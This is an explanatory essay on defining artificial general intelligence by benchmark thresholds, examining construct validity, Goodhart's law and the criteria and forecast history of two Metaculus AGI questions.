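# Benchmark thresholds as definitions of artificial general intelligence

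## What AGI means and what a benchmark threshold is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do any intellectual task a human can. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper on military technology. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The term now appears in company charters, in policy papers and on websites where people forecast the year AGI will arrive.

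A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Under a threshold definition, a system counts as AGI once it reaches stated scores on stated benchmarks. The score is a measurable proxy for general intelligence, which nobody can measure directly. Whether it is a good proxy depends partly on what AGI means, and researchers have defined AGI in quite different ways.

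### Competing definitions

The most abstract answer leaves humans out altogether. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Nobody can compute this number for a real system, since there are infinitely many environments and no general procedure finds K. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats it as a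 theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes progress as a rise in an agent's hypothetical Legg–Hutter score. The formula ranks agents but does not set a score at which one becomes an AGI.

Sixteen years later, Legg was among the Google DeepMind researchers who returned to measuring AI against humans. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), they compared nine earlier definitions and concluded that two things matter, which they combined into a grid: how well a system performs (depth) and over how wide a range of tasks (generality).

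| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems at this level | General systems at this level, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
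| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None |

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question, so the grid compares a system's English essays with those of fluent writers. A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. It must be able to learn new skills but need not perform physical tasks. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most people have meant by AGI. It is a lower bar than "any intellectual task a human can do", because a system can fail some tasks and still qualify. In September 2025 Morris and colleagues issued a revised version that renamed Level 4, formerly "Virtuoso". Benjamin Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the revision still placed AI at "Emerging".

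OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". An advantage of this definition is that economists already measure the value of work. But Morris and colleagues point out that some abilities people associate with intelligence have no clear price, and that a system might be capable of valuable work but never do it because the law or public opinion prevents it. They would rather judge a system by what it can do than by what its owners have deployed it to do. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither autonomy nor work. A system could meet one of these definitions and not the other.

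Definitions by test score instead specify the tests a system must pass. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, proposed an early one in 2022. As *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) summarizes it, a single system would have to succeed at three or more of five tasks, which included understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Later proposals are more numerical. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) attaches labels such as "Baby AGI" to "hard gates", including a score of at least 0.5 for coordination. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and a system reaches a level only if its worst result in every family clears that family's threshold. Strong reasoning therefore cannot make up for a poor memory,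 as it could in an average. Its AGI level also requires sustained self-improvement, which the ordinary notion of AGI does not include. Two forecasting questions on the website Metaculus and a ten-part "AGI Score" also define AGI by test score.

Many researchers implicitly define AGI by benchmark scores. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, observes that evaluators often use broad benchmark performance as a proxy for generality, so AGI comes to mean high scores on many tasks. He argues that, strictly, such scores describe performance only on the particular mix of tasks in the tests.

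### Why forecasters want a threshold

Suppose a forecasting site asks people to predict when an AI system will be able to do any intellectual task a human can. Someone eventually has to decide whether this has happened, but Majumdar points out that the phrase doesn't specify which tasks, what counts as ability, what resources the system may use or how much failure is acceptable. Two forecasters could agree on every fact about a new system and still disagree about whether it qualifies. Their forecasts would then differ partly because they interpret the question differently, and nobody could tell from the predicted dates how much of the difference this explains.

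Resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide how a question is settled, exist to prevent this. A named test with a cut-off score makes good resolution criteria because anyone can look up the result. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) quotes Pamela McCorduck's old complaint that whenever a computer managed something clever, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. Setting the score in advance keeps such objections from changing the outcome.

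Even the careful conceptual definitions do badly here. Morris and colleagues considered a rule requiring a system to pass, say, 90% of an AGI benchmark at a given level, but they declined to adopt one and did not propose a benchmark. They expected the right figure to be very high but below 100%, since individual humans are uneven too, and they called the choice an open research question. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades definitions on how well they could settle a dispute, finds two related faults in Morris and colleagues' framework: the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification, and there is no fixed procedure for changing levels or benchmarks later.

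A bet on "Competent AGI" may never resolve cleanly. Betting on a test score instead solves that problem, but whoever chooses the tests then decides what AGI means, and those tests may measure the wrong thing.

### When a score is an adequate proxy

Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did, since nobody can observe intelligence or extraversion directly. They call the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure its construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to AI through a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Just over half of the benchmark articles (53.4%) presented any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Most articles defined what they claimed to measure, but reviewers judged nearly half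 of those definitions contested. Construct validity is harder to establish for an AGI threshold than for these benchmarks, which have comparatively modest targets such as reasoning or code generation.

One check that psychologists use is whether different tests of the same ability agree. If several mathematics benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together, and they should do so more closely than scores on tests of something else. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces these two requirements, convergent and discriminant validity, to a paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl from 1955. For a threshold definition of AGI, it helps to break the matter into four more direct questions:

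1. Is meeting the threshold necessary for AGI? If it is not, there can be false negatives, systems that are AGI but miss the threshold.
2. Is meeting it sufficient? If it is not, there can be false positives, systems that meet the threshold but are not AGI.
3. Does the score track the ability as systems improve?
4. Does it still track the ability once developers aim at the score?

Chess is the standard example because people once took it seriously as a test. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell wrote that the game involves planning, evaluation and several varieties of learning, and many researchers then thought it demanded the whole range of rational thought. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Chollet writes that researchers had learned how to build a chess machine, but that neither the machine nor the knowledge carried over to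 anything except similar board games. Human players do use the abilities Newell listed, but a machine could win by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Legg and Hutter also noted that chess reduces largely to brute-force search. If anyone had defined AGI as beating the world champion, Deep Blue would have been a false positive.

The same threshold would have produced false negatives, because a machine with the full range of an ordinary capable adult's abilities would have lost to Kasparov, as almost every human does. Less demanding thresholds can also produce false negatives. A rule requiring all five of Marcus's tasks would exclude a machine for lacking arms, though his own rule lets it skip the kitchen task and pass on others. Bean and colleagues found that about a fifth of benchmarks demand a specific output format, which can make a model fail a question even when the content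 of its answer is correct.

Nobody now proposes chess alone as the test, and a defender of thresholds can fairly reply that Deep Blue shows only that one test is too few. A varied set is harder to pass with one trick. Morris and colleagues partly agree. They hold that a single task that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system falls short of a level. They would also accept, for practical purposes, that a system had reached the level if it passed the great majority of a broad suite, because any remaining failures would be too odd to matter. However, their position depends mostly on testers continuing to add new tasks to the suite. A threshold in a forecasting question usually doesn't meet that condition, because its tests are fixed on the day the question opens.

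Whether a benchmark score tracks general intelligence is a separate question from where to set the threshold. Chess programs grew stronger for decades without becoming more general, so a rising chess rating was not evidence of general intelligence. Chollet explains that this can happen with any task, because engineers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge of the task or feeding it more examples, and neither necessarily improves how it handles unfamiliar tasks. A score may also track an ability over only part of its range. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so good results would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

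A benchmark can also lose its value when companies deliberately compete on it, even if it tracked an ability well before. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which in its popular form holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Chollet reports that winning models on Kaggle, a site for data-analysis competitions, often fit the contest so closely that nobody can use them on the real version of the problem. He also cites OpenAI Five, a system that trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

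Optimizing for a score does no harm when the score measures everything one wants, as winning does for someone who wants only a chess machine. AGI is close to the opposite case, because it is meant to be competent at tasks nobody listed. Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping test questions private and having an independent party audit the results. This is well worth doing because it should stop a system from reciting answers it has seen, but developers who know what kind of question to expect can still train for that kind.

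### Tests made for people

Many benchmarks borrow from human examinations, which work rather well for humans. In 1905, Alfred Binet developed the first modern intelligence test, in which children did 30 short tasks such as counting coins and remembering digits. It predicted how they would do at school, even though school requires many skills the test didn't cover. Legg and Hutter note that modern IQ tests are among the most reliable tests in psychology and also predict academic performance.

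The prediction works for people because their abilities are correlated. As Chollet puts it, no one is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned the game using a general capacity that would also work for other things. This reasoning infers how a person acquired a skill from the fact that they have it. A machine may have acquired the skill some other way, in which case the inference is unfounded.

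Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, make this precise with a condition called measurement invariance. Write X for the answers to a test, ξ for the underlying trait and g for a group of test-takers. The condition is

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where F is the distribution of answers. In words, among test-takers with the same true level of the trait, it makes no difference to the answers which group they come from. If the condition fails between humans and language models, equal scores need not mean equal ability. Their own comparison is a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm: it may display a number, but the arm has no pulse. They also give an example from personality testing. Human averages on a five-point scale tend to lie near the middle, and the questionnaires reverse the wording of some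 items, so a model that gives the same answer to every item can come out looking like an average person.

This argument is easy to take too far, because a law exam score does show how well a model answers such questions, and it would be enough if the job consisted of answering them. But it doesn't establish abilities that the exam never tested. Burnell and colleagues would keep human baselines but test ten mental faculties separately, and they find large gaps in the existing benchmarks for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). In their view, even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions. A medical board can examine a candidate's knowledge and assume that she notices her own mistakes and will remember what a patient told her days earlier, but in a machine these abilities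 have to be checked.

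## The 2020 forecasting question on weakly general AI

Metaculus question 3479, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened on 18 January 2020. In it, a user called Anthony asked forecasters when somebody would build and announce an AI system able to pass four tests. The word "weakly" was added later. The original title was *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and any system that passed the tests counted as an AGI. Anthony wrote in that version that AGI is hard to define precisely and that he wanted a definition closer to established benchmarks. He conceded that his definition set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than another Metaculus question, about machines matching human intelligence in an adversarial test.

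Under the original terms, a single unified system must be able to:

1. reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
2. score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as Winogrande, on which humans also reach 90%;
3. match the 75th percentile of that year's students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, working only from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
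4. learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from visual input and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of real-time play.

Anthony described all four as easy for a typical college-educated person. That understates the difficulty of the SAT, the American college admission exam, because three quarters of the students who take it score below the 75th percentile (600 points in 2016). He did not explain why he chose each test, but he seems to have wanted to cover conversation, common sense, mathematical reasoning from a printed page, and learning an unfamiliar task from experience.

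### The Turing test

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to work out whether it is a person or a machine. The Loebner Prize was an annual Turing test contest. Its silver medal was for the first program that judges could not tell from a human in typed conversation, and no program ever won it. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, ranks this as the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one, in which a judge who notices a weakness can keep probing it.

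Language models quickly got better at passing as human, though their results depended heavily on their prompts. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 convinced judges it was human 50% of the time with the best prompt and 6% with the worst, compared with 66% for human participants. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) gave participants five minutes with either a person or a machine. The participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67%.

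The strongest evidence comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), which used a stricter design. Each participant talked for five minutes with a person and a machine simultaneously, then decided which was the person. Jones and Bergen randomized and pre-registered the experiment and ran it on two independent populations.

| System | How often participants took it for the human |
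|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same prompt | 56% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

A machine that judges could not tell from a person would score 50% on this test. The score of Meta's LLaMa-3.1 did not differ significantly from 50%. Judges who compared GPT-4.5 with a real person picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

This is good evidence that GPT-4.5 can pass a short test with ordinary judges. It is less clear whether it could win a Loebner silver medal, since a longer conversation with experienced judges would be harder. Anthony did not specify how long the conversation should be or who should judge it. Metaculus's later question on general AI requires two hours of adversarial conversation.

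The test also does not reliably measure general intelligence. ELIZA, a 1960s program that matches patterns in the user's sentences and fills in templates, did about as well as GPT-4o, a model that can write software, so the scores cannot be tracking general intelligence over that range. In their 2024 study, Jones and Bergen analysed how participants reached their decisions and concluded that style and social or emotional cues mattered more than intelligence as traditionally understood. The test can also produce false negatives, because an AGI trained never to pretend to be human would fail the first time it was asked directly whether it was human.

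### Winograd questions and the SAT

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves using common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't determine which object is meant, so the designers expected a machine to need some knowledge of objects and containers. Winogrande is a much larger collection of such problems, filtered to remove those that a program could answer from word associations.

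The claim that GPT-3 passed this test is common but poorly supported. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made it in a February 2026 post, which Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) summarizes. He also credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. However, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reported just under 90% on the original Winograd problems and under 80% on Winogrande. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave 87.5% on Winogrande, still slightly short of 90%. Later models have very probably cleared 90%, but a high score on a public test from 2019 is weaker evidence of common sense than it would have been in 2020, because the problems and answers have been available to anyone collecting training data.

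The evidence for the SAT score is better. According to Blockchain.News, GPT-4 reached about the 90th percentile in 2023, well above the threshold. But the score counts only if the system reads the exam from images of the pages, rather than typed-out questions, and had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. Other mathematics problems are allowed in the training data if they are arguably distinct from SAT exams.

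Anthony's limit on SAT papers in training data was a sensible precaution against contamination in 2020, when a research team might still assemble its data by hand. Developers now train models on a large part of the public web, where SAT papers and practice books are common, and they rarely publish a list of what they used. A model could therefore be excellent at mathematics and still be excluded because of its training data, and nobody outside the company could check whether it had broken the rule.

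The limit was still in the text in about March 2023, the approximate date of Our World in Data's copy, *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). Metaculus appears to have dropped it by February 2026, which was probably right because the condition had become impossible to verify. The standard was therefore not fixed in advance, though this change made the test easier rather than harder.

### Montezuma's Revenge

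The fourth test, unlike the others, requires the system to learn something. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through an underground temple, climbing ladders, avoiding traps and collecting keys that open doors. Points are rare, so a program that learns by trial and error may play for a very long time before scoring any. This made the game notoriously difficult for AI researchers in the 2010s.

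The limit of 100 hours matters as much as the 24 rooms. DeepMind's Agent57, announced in 2020, was the first system to beat a human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set, including Montezuma's Revenge. DeepMind researchers later wrote that it had needed nearly 80 billion frames of play. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames, so Agent57 had several thousand times more practice than the limit allows. Agent57 also could not hold a conversation or take an exam.

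Language models, by contrast, already know what keys and ladders are for, and have probably read guides to this game, but they may struggle to see the screen and control the character. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post, tested Operator, OpenAI's first agent for using a computer, on a much simpler homemade platform game. Operator worked out a poorly explained grappling tool and used it to finish a puzzle. It also got stuck on a ladder because it could not see that it was moving upwards, and it finished only after the blogger told it to keep pressing the key.

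The blogger concludes that Operator satisfied the original intention of the Montezuma test. This seems too generous. Part of that intention was that the system should learn from what it sees, and here a person supplied the information that the system had failed to see. The post does make a fair distinction between working out what to do and being able to do it on screen, and the question requires both. (Its author also attributes the two-hour Turing test to this question. The two Metaculus questions are easy to mix up.)

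The attempt closest to the question's terms came in September 2026, when Joey Krug ran OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on Montezuma's Revenge itself, though he doubted that his run met them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on that benchmark's puzzle games with the organization's standard harness. This is one good reason to expect Astra to be strong at games like Montezuma's Revenge, but a strong player can still fail to meet the question's conditions.

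Another experiment from the same month illustrates the difficulty. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had Astra play through Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game. The game-control software paused the game while Astra was thinking, then resumed it to carry out the planned moves. Astra received screenshots and the player character's position. The run took about 24 hours and 3,336 calls to the software, and CozyBlaze cautioned against treating it as a benchmark.

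If someone used the same arrangement to play Montezuma's Revenge, the pauses might be acceptable, because the question allows the "equivalent" of 100 hours, which can be read as time on the game's own clock. But they would remove the need for quick reactions, which is part of what makes the game hard for people. Position data would be a more serious breach, since the question limits the system to "just visual inputs". If the model had memorized a map of the temple from a guide, it would be debatable whether it had learned the game at all. Anthony excluded prior exposure to SAT exams but didn't mention prior exposure to the game.

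### The requirement of a single system

Mollick's three passes belong to three different models, so none of them counts towards the question. Anthony required a "single unified software system", integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during a game. He wanted to rule out a set of specialized programs combined into one package, not to add introspection as a fifth ability.

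Without this clause, a developer could put a chatbot, an exam solver and an Atari agent behind one menu and call the result general, even though each component, like Deep Blue, could do only its own job. Adding more components would not help with a task that nobody had planned for. The clause therefore bears more directly on generality than any other part of the question.

It is also the hardest part to apply. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test with a persona prompt that would be useless in an Atari game, and any language model needs some software to press the buttons. One model with different prompts and tools presumably still counts as one system, but not if it hands the controller to a separately trained Atari agent. A model that writes its own game-playing program and runs it is a less clear case. If people disagree, Anthony and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote, so a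 hard case would depend on expert opinion, which numerical thresholds are meant to make unnecessary.

Passes by different models are still useful evidence for forecasters. When GPT-3 was new, a good result on sentence puzzles gave little reason to expect the same model to do well in mathematics. A recent general-purpose model that is better than GPT-4 at mathematics and better than GPT-4.5 at conversation would very likely pass both of the tests they passed. One model is therefore more likely to have the range of abilities the clause requires, but somebody still has to take it through all four tests.

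### Why the forecast moved later

Stored copies of the Metaculus page let readers track the median forecast, the date by which the community thinks a qualifying system is as likely as not to have appeared. Some copies have no reliable date, but most of these can be ordered by the number of forecasters.

| Copy of the page | Forecasters | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, before July 2025 | 1,516 | 12 November 2027 | December 2025 to June 2032 |
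| Metaculus, before July 2025 | 1,523 | 21 October 2027 | December 2025 to March 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | 1,663 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | 1,674 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 |
| Metaculus, about 30 October 2025 | about 1,700 | 17 October 2027 | not shown |
| Metaculus, probably after October 2025 | about 1,700 | 21 November 2027 | not shown |

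On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a forecast date of 23 August 2028, with about 1,800 forecasters, and the question was still open. The Metaculus median had been 18 October 2025 when traders opened *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a betting market on the same subject. The date has moved in both directions, but since August 2025 it has moved 16 months later, while models improved a great deal.

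It would be natural to conclude that forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI. However, the passage of time can account for most of the change. In July 2025 the community gave a 25% chance that a qualifying system would appear before 28 December 2025. Once that date had passed without one, forecasters had to spread their belief over the remaining 75%. The new median is where the old forecast reaches

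25% + 75%/2 = 62.5%,

which is halfway, in probability, between the old median of 2 May 2027 and the old upper quartile of 9 May 2030. Spreading the probability evenly between those two dates puts the new median in early November 2028. The actual figure for July 2026 was slightly earlier. This is a rough calculation, and a changing crowd does not update like a single careful person, but it shows that the median could move this far without anyone learning anything except that the question hadn't resolved.

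A year of better models didn't pull the date forward, perhaps partly because the models had little left to improve on in the question's tests. If most forecasters thought, as Mollick did, that models had already passed three of the tests, further progress in mathematics or conversation would not bring resolution any closer. The trader who bet against weak AGI arriving by the end of 2025 gave two reasons, Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement of a unified system.

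Lack of ability is a plausible explanation only for the game, where there is little evidence of a general model playing from the screen alone. Even there, forecasters do not seem to have thought the ability was far away. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a limit of 30 minutes, much less than question 3479's 100 hours, and an undated copy shows a median forecast of 29 April 2026. This is weak evidence, because only 62 people had forecast and the detailed conditions may differ. But it suggests that the wording of question 3479 and the absence of a full demonstration have delayed its resolution more than any limit on what models can do.

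The question can resolve if someone shows one system meeting every criterion, or if its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it can. Nobody has much reason to provide the demonstration. A leading company could perhaps do so with a few days of testing, but its customers do not need a system that solves sentence puzzles or plays a game from the 1980s. If a company did run the tests successfully, the resolution date would be the day somebody first publicly described the system and its capabilities, which could be well before the testing.

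## The forecasting question that sets MMLU and coding targets

Seven months after Anthony's question opened, the forecaster Matthew Barnett wrote a more demanding one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus question 5121), which opened on 23 August 2020. People who quote a Metaculus date for AGI usually take it from this question. Barnett kept the requirement that a single system pass four tests, but he made the Turing test much harder and replaced the other three.

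Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, has a copy with the original wording. In Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a single unified software system must be able to:

1. reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio files;
2. assemble a model car, a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4 from about 2021 or something equivalent, by following instructions written for people;
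3. score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and at least 90% on average across the subjects;
4. solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, with its first answer to each.

Anthony had described his four tests as easy for a typical college-educated person. Barnett required only that "at least some humans" could complete each of his, which allows much harder tests. Very few people could average 90% across 57 academic subjects, so a machine with the abilities of one capable adult would fail. Barnett's standard makes more sense if AGI has to match whichever human is good at each task, which is a natural reading of "any intellectual task a human can do".

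### The Turing test and the model car

Barnett's judges have two hours to tell a person from a machine, compared with five minutes for Jones and Bergen's participants. They are instructed to ask difficult questions that favour humans and to do their best to expose the machine. Two hours is long enough to teach the hidden partner an invented card game and play several rounds, or to ask for details about something the partner claimed an hour earlier. A humanlike tone would not be enough to pass. Passing would be much better evidence of general intelligence than passing the short version, in which ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o.

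However, Barnett did not specify how many judges the system must fool, and he left Metaculus's administrators to decide whether a test was well designed. (In a later question about the Turing test alone he did set a pass mark: at least half of the judges must rate the machine more human than at least a fifth of the human participants.)

As in the short test, a very capable system could fail because nobody had trained it to pass as human. Most chatbots would give themselves away by replying too fast, knowing too much, or refusing in a recognizable style to explain how to make a chemical weapon. A company that sells a helpful assistant has little reason to hide these traits.

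The only physical test is building a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, a Formula One car. The system has to do this autonomously "when equipped with appropriate actuators". The testers may therefore supply the robot's arms and hands, leaving the system only to control them. One successful demonstration is enough, so a system that built the car once after many failures could qualify. One success is also enough for the Turing test, even though the system is supposed to pass that test "reliably".

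The question resolves by whichever of these comes first: a direct demonstration of one system meeting all four criteria, a "confident credible statement" by its developers that an existing system can meet them, or a majority vote of a committee made up of Barnett and two AI experts he chooses. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would not be enough, because the statement has to cover these four criteria, including the car. The resolution date works as it does for question 3479.

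The MMLU and APPS criteria are numerical, but forecasters may still have to estimate the scores when nobody has run the tests. Ånestrand (2025) noted in *Forecasting AGI*, a survey of AGI forecasts, that most of the best models had no result on either benchmark. He had to guess how OpenAI's o3 would do on APPS from its score on a different coding test, and he put it above 50%.

### The missing floor for each subject

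The MMLU criterion has changed since 2020. On 4 February 2025, Ånestrand quoted both parts of it, the 75% floor in every subject and the 90% average. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves a copy of the Metaculus page from 15 March 2026 that has only the average, so Metaculus seems to have removed the floor between those dates.

The floor was the part of the criterion that had most to do with generality. Suppose a system scores 95% in 53 subjects and guesses at random in the other four, which gives it 25% because each question has four options. Its average is

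(53 × 95% + 4 × 25%) / 57 = 90.1%.

A system can pass the amended criterion while knowing nothing about, say, accounting, law, virology and nutrition. Under the original wording, it would have failed in each of those four subjects. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* sets a minimum for each family of tests to rule out such gaps.

It isn't clear why Metaculus made the change. One good reason would be that some of the questions are wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025) rechecked 5,700 questions by hand across all 57 subjects and found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed. An error can be as minor as unclear wording. But if the official answer is wrong for more than a quarter of a subject's questions, a system that answers every question correctly will fall below the 75% floor, while one that has memorized the official answers will pass.

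Another possible reason is that developers tend to publish a single overall MMLU score, so outsiders could not easily check 57 separate ones. A smaller Metaculus question about MMLU, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions* (2020), gives some idea of the difficulty. It was still open in November 2025 with a median forecast of 5 January 2026, yet a quarter of the forecast probability lay before the start of 2025. Perhaps some of its 91 forecasters thought a model had already qualified and were waiting for someone to confirm it, though others may have forgotten to update old forecasts.

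Metaculus could have kept the floor and switched to corrected questions, which *Are We Done with MMLU?* provides. Instead, it dropped the floor, which made the standard easier after about 1,500 people had forecast on it, much as removing the SAT limit did for question 3479. The change probably has little effect on the resolution date, since the car and the two-hour conversation look harder than the exam with or without the floor. But the question now measures breadth of knowledge less well than Barnett intended.

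### A month of remote work

A more serious complaint is that a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to hold down a job. An exam question takes a person a minute or two, an interview problem perhaps an hour, and the Turing test lasts two hours. No criterion requires the system to remember anything or pursue a goal from one week to the next. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, objects in its review of forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, that the definition omits acting over long periods and having new scientific insights. Ånestrand cautions that a system might pass and still not be agentic enough to replace human workers.

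The example of a bookkeeper who works from home for a small furniture company shows how much the tests leave out. The table lists some of what she has to do in an ordinary month and whether each criterion checks it. "Partly" means that a test uses the ability in a shorter or easier form, or only if a judge happens to ask.

| What the month requires | Turing test | Model car | MMLU | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
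| Know the rules of accounting | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Write tactful emails to customers who pay late | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read photographs of crumpled receipts | Partly | No | No | No |
| Write a short program that matches payments to invoices | No | No | No | Yes |
| Learn new accounting software halfway through the month | Partly | No | No | No |
| Spot a fraudulent request to change a supplier's bank details | Partly | No | No | No |
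| Close the month's accounts in 20 steps that depend on each other | No | Partly | No | No |
| Find a mistake from two weeks ago and correct everything it affected | No | Partly | No | No |
| Remember on the 28th a discount that a supplier agreed to on the 3rd | No | No | No | No |
| Decide what to do first, and when to ask the owner | No | No | No | No |

The tests cover her knowledge and her individual tasks fairly well. They are weak on whatever connects one day's work to the next. Closing the accounts shows why this matters. If a system gets each of the 20 steps right 90% of the time, and never notices an error, it gets all 20 right with probability

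0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing 20 independent steps without an error is 82%. Steps in a real job are not independent, and many errors are harmless. But a system that scores 90%, which counts as a pass on both MMLU and APPS, could be useless in a long chain of work unless it also catches its own mistakes. Neither test measures this, because a wrong answer loses a mark but doesn't affect the next question.

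A system that passes the four tests might still be able to do the bookkeeper's job. The tests do not check for memory, but a developer can give a model a place to store notes, and a model that can write programs and hold a difficult two-hour conversation might use those notes very well. Finding out whether it would requires experiments on remote work. The four criteria do not test this, which is a serious gap in a definition of AGI, since ordinary people can keep a job for a month.

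The model car test deserves more credit as a measure of office work than it usually gets, because it is the only test made up of many steps in which an early error causes trouble later. If the system fits a suspension arm backwards, the mistake may not show until the wheel won't go on, and the system then has to find the cause and take part of the car apart. A bookkeeper tracing an old mistake does something similar. Unfortunately, the test also requires dexterous hands, which bookkeeping doesn't.

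### Whether four unlike tests show generality

Defenders of the question can reasonably reply that it does not matter that the tests omit most of a job, because the same system has to pass all four. Conversation, mechanical assembly, academic knowledge and programming have little in common, so a system that could handle all of them would presumably have some general ability that extended to bookkeeping and much else. Barnett kept Anthony's requirement of a unified system, which supports this argument.

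The term "unified" describes how a system was built and gives little information about how it was trained. Under Barnett's original terms, a developer could train one neural network on exam questions, programming problems and thousands of hours of robot assembly. The network would have no separate part for building cars and could report its progress aloud as it worked, so it would meet the unity requirement as Barnett explains it. Yet its skill at assembling cars might come entirely from practice at assembling things, in which case it would not show how the network handles an unfamiliar task.

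Metaculus staff have recognized this weakness. When Metaculus considered running an annual AGI benchmarking event, it planned to change the tasks every year without telling developers beforehand, so that they could not optimize for them directly. It also wanted to rank systems by how general they are instead of classifying each as general or not. Question 5121 has neither feature. Its exam questions and programming problems have been public for years, and its text specifies the model car.

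The reply is much stronger for the Turing test. Nobody can train a system on the judges' questions in advance, because the judges make them up during the conversation and can change direction whenever they notice a weakness. To pass two hours of such questioning, a system would have to handle many tasks that its developers had not foreseen. If question 5121 measures generality, most of the evidence for that comes from the Turing test. The other three tests add particular skills, and the unity requirement prevents a developer from borrowing those skills from another system.

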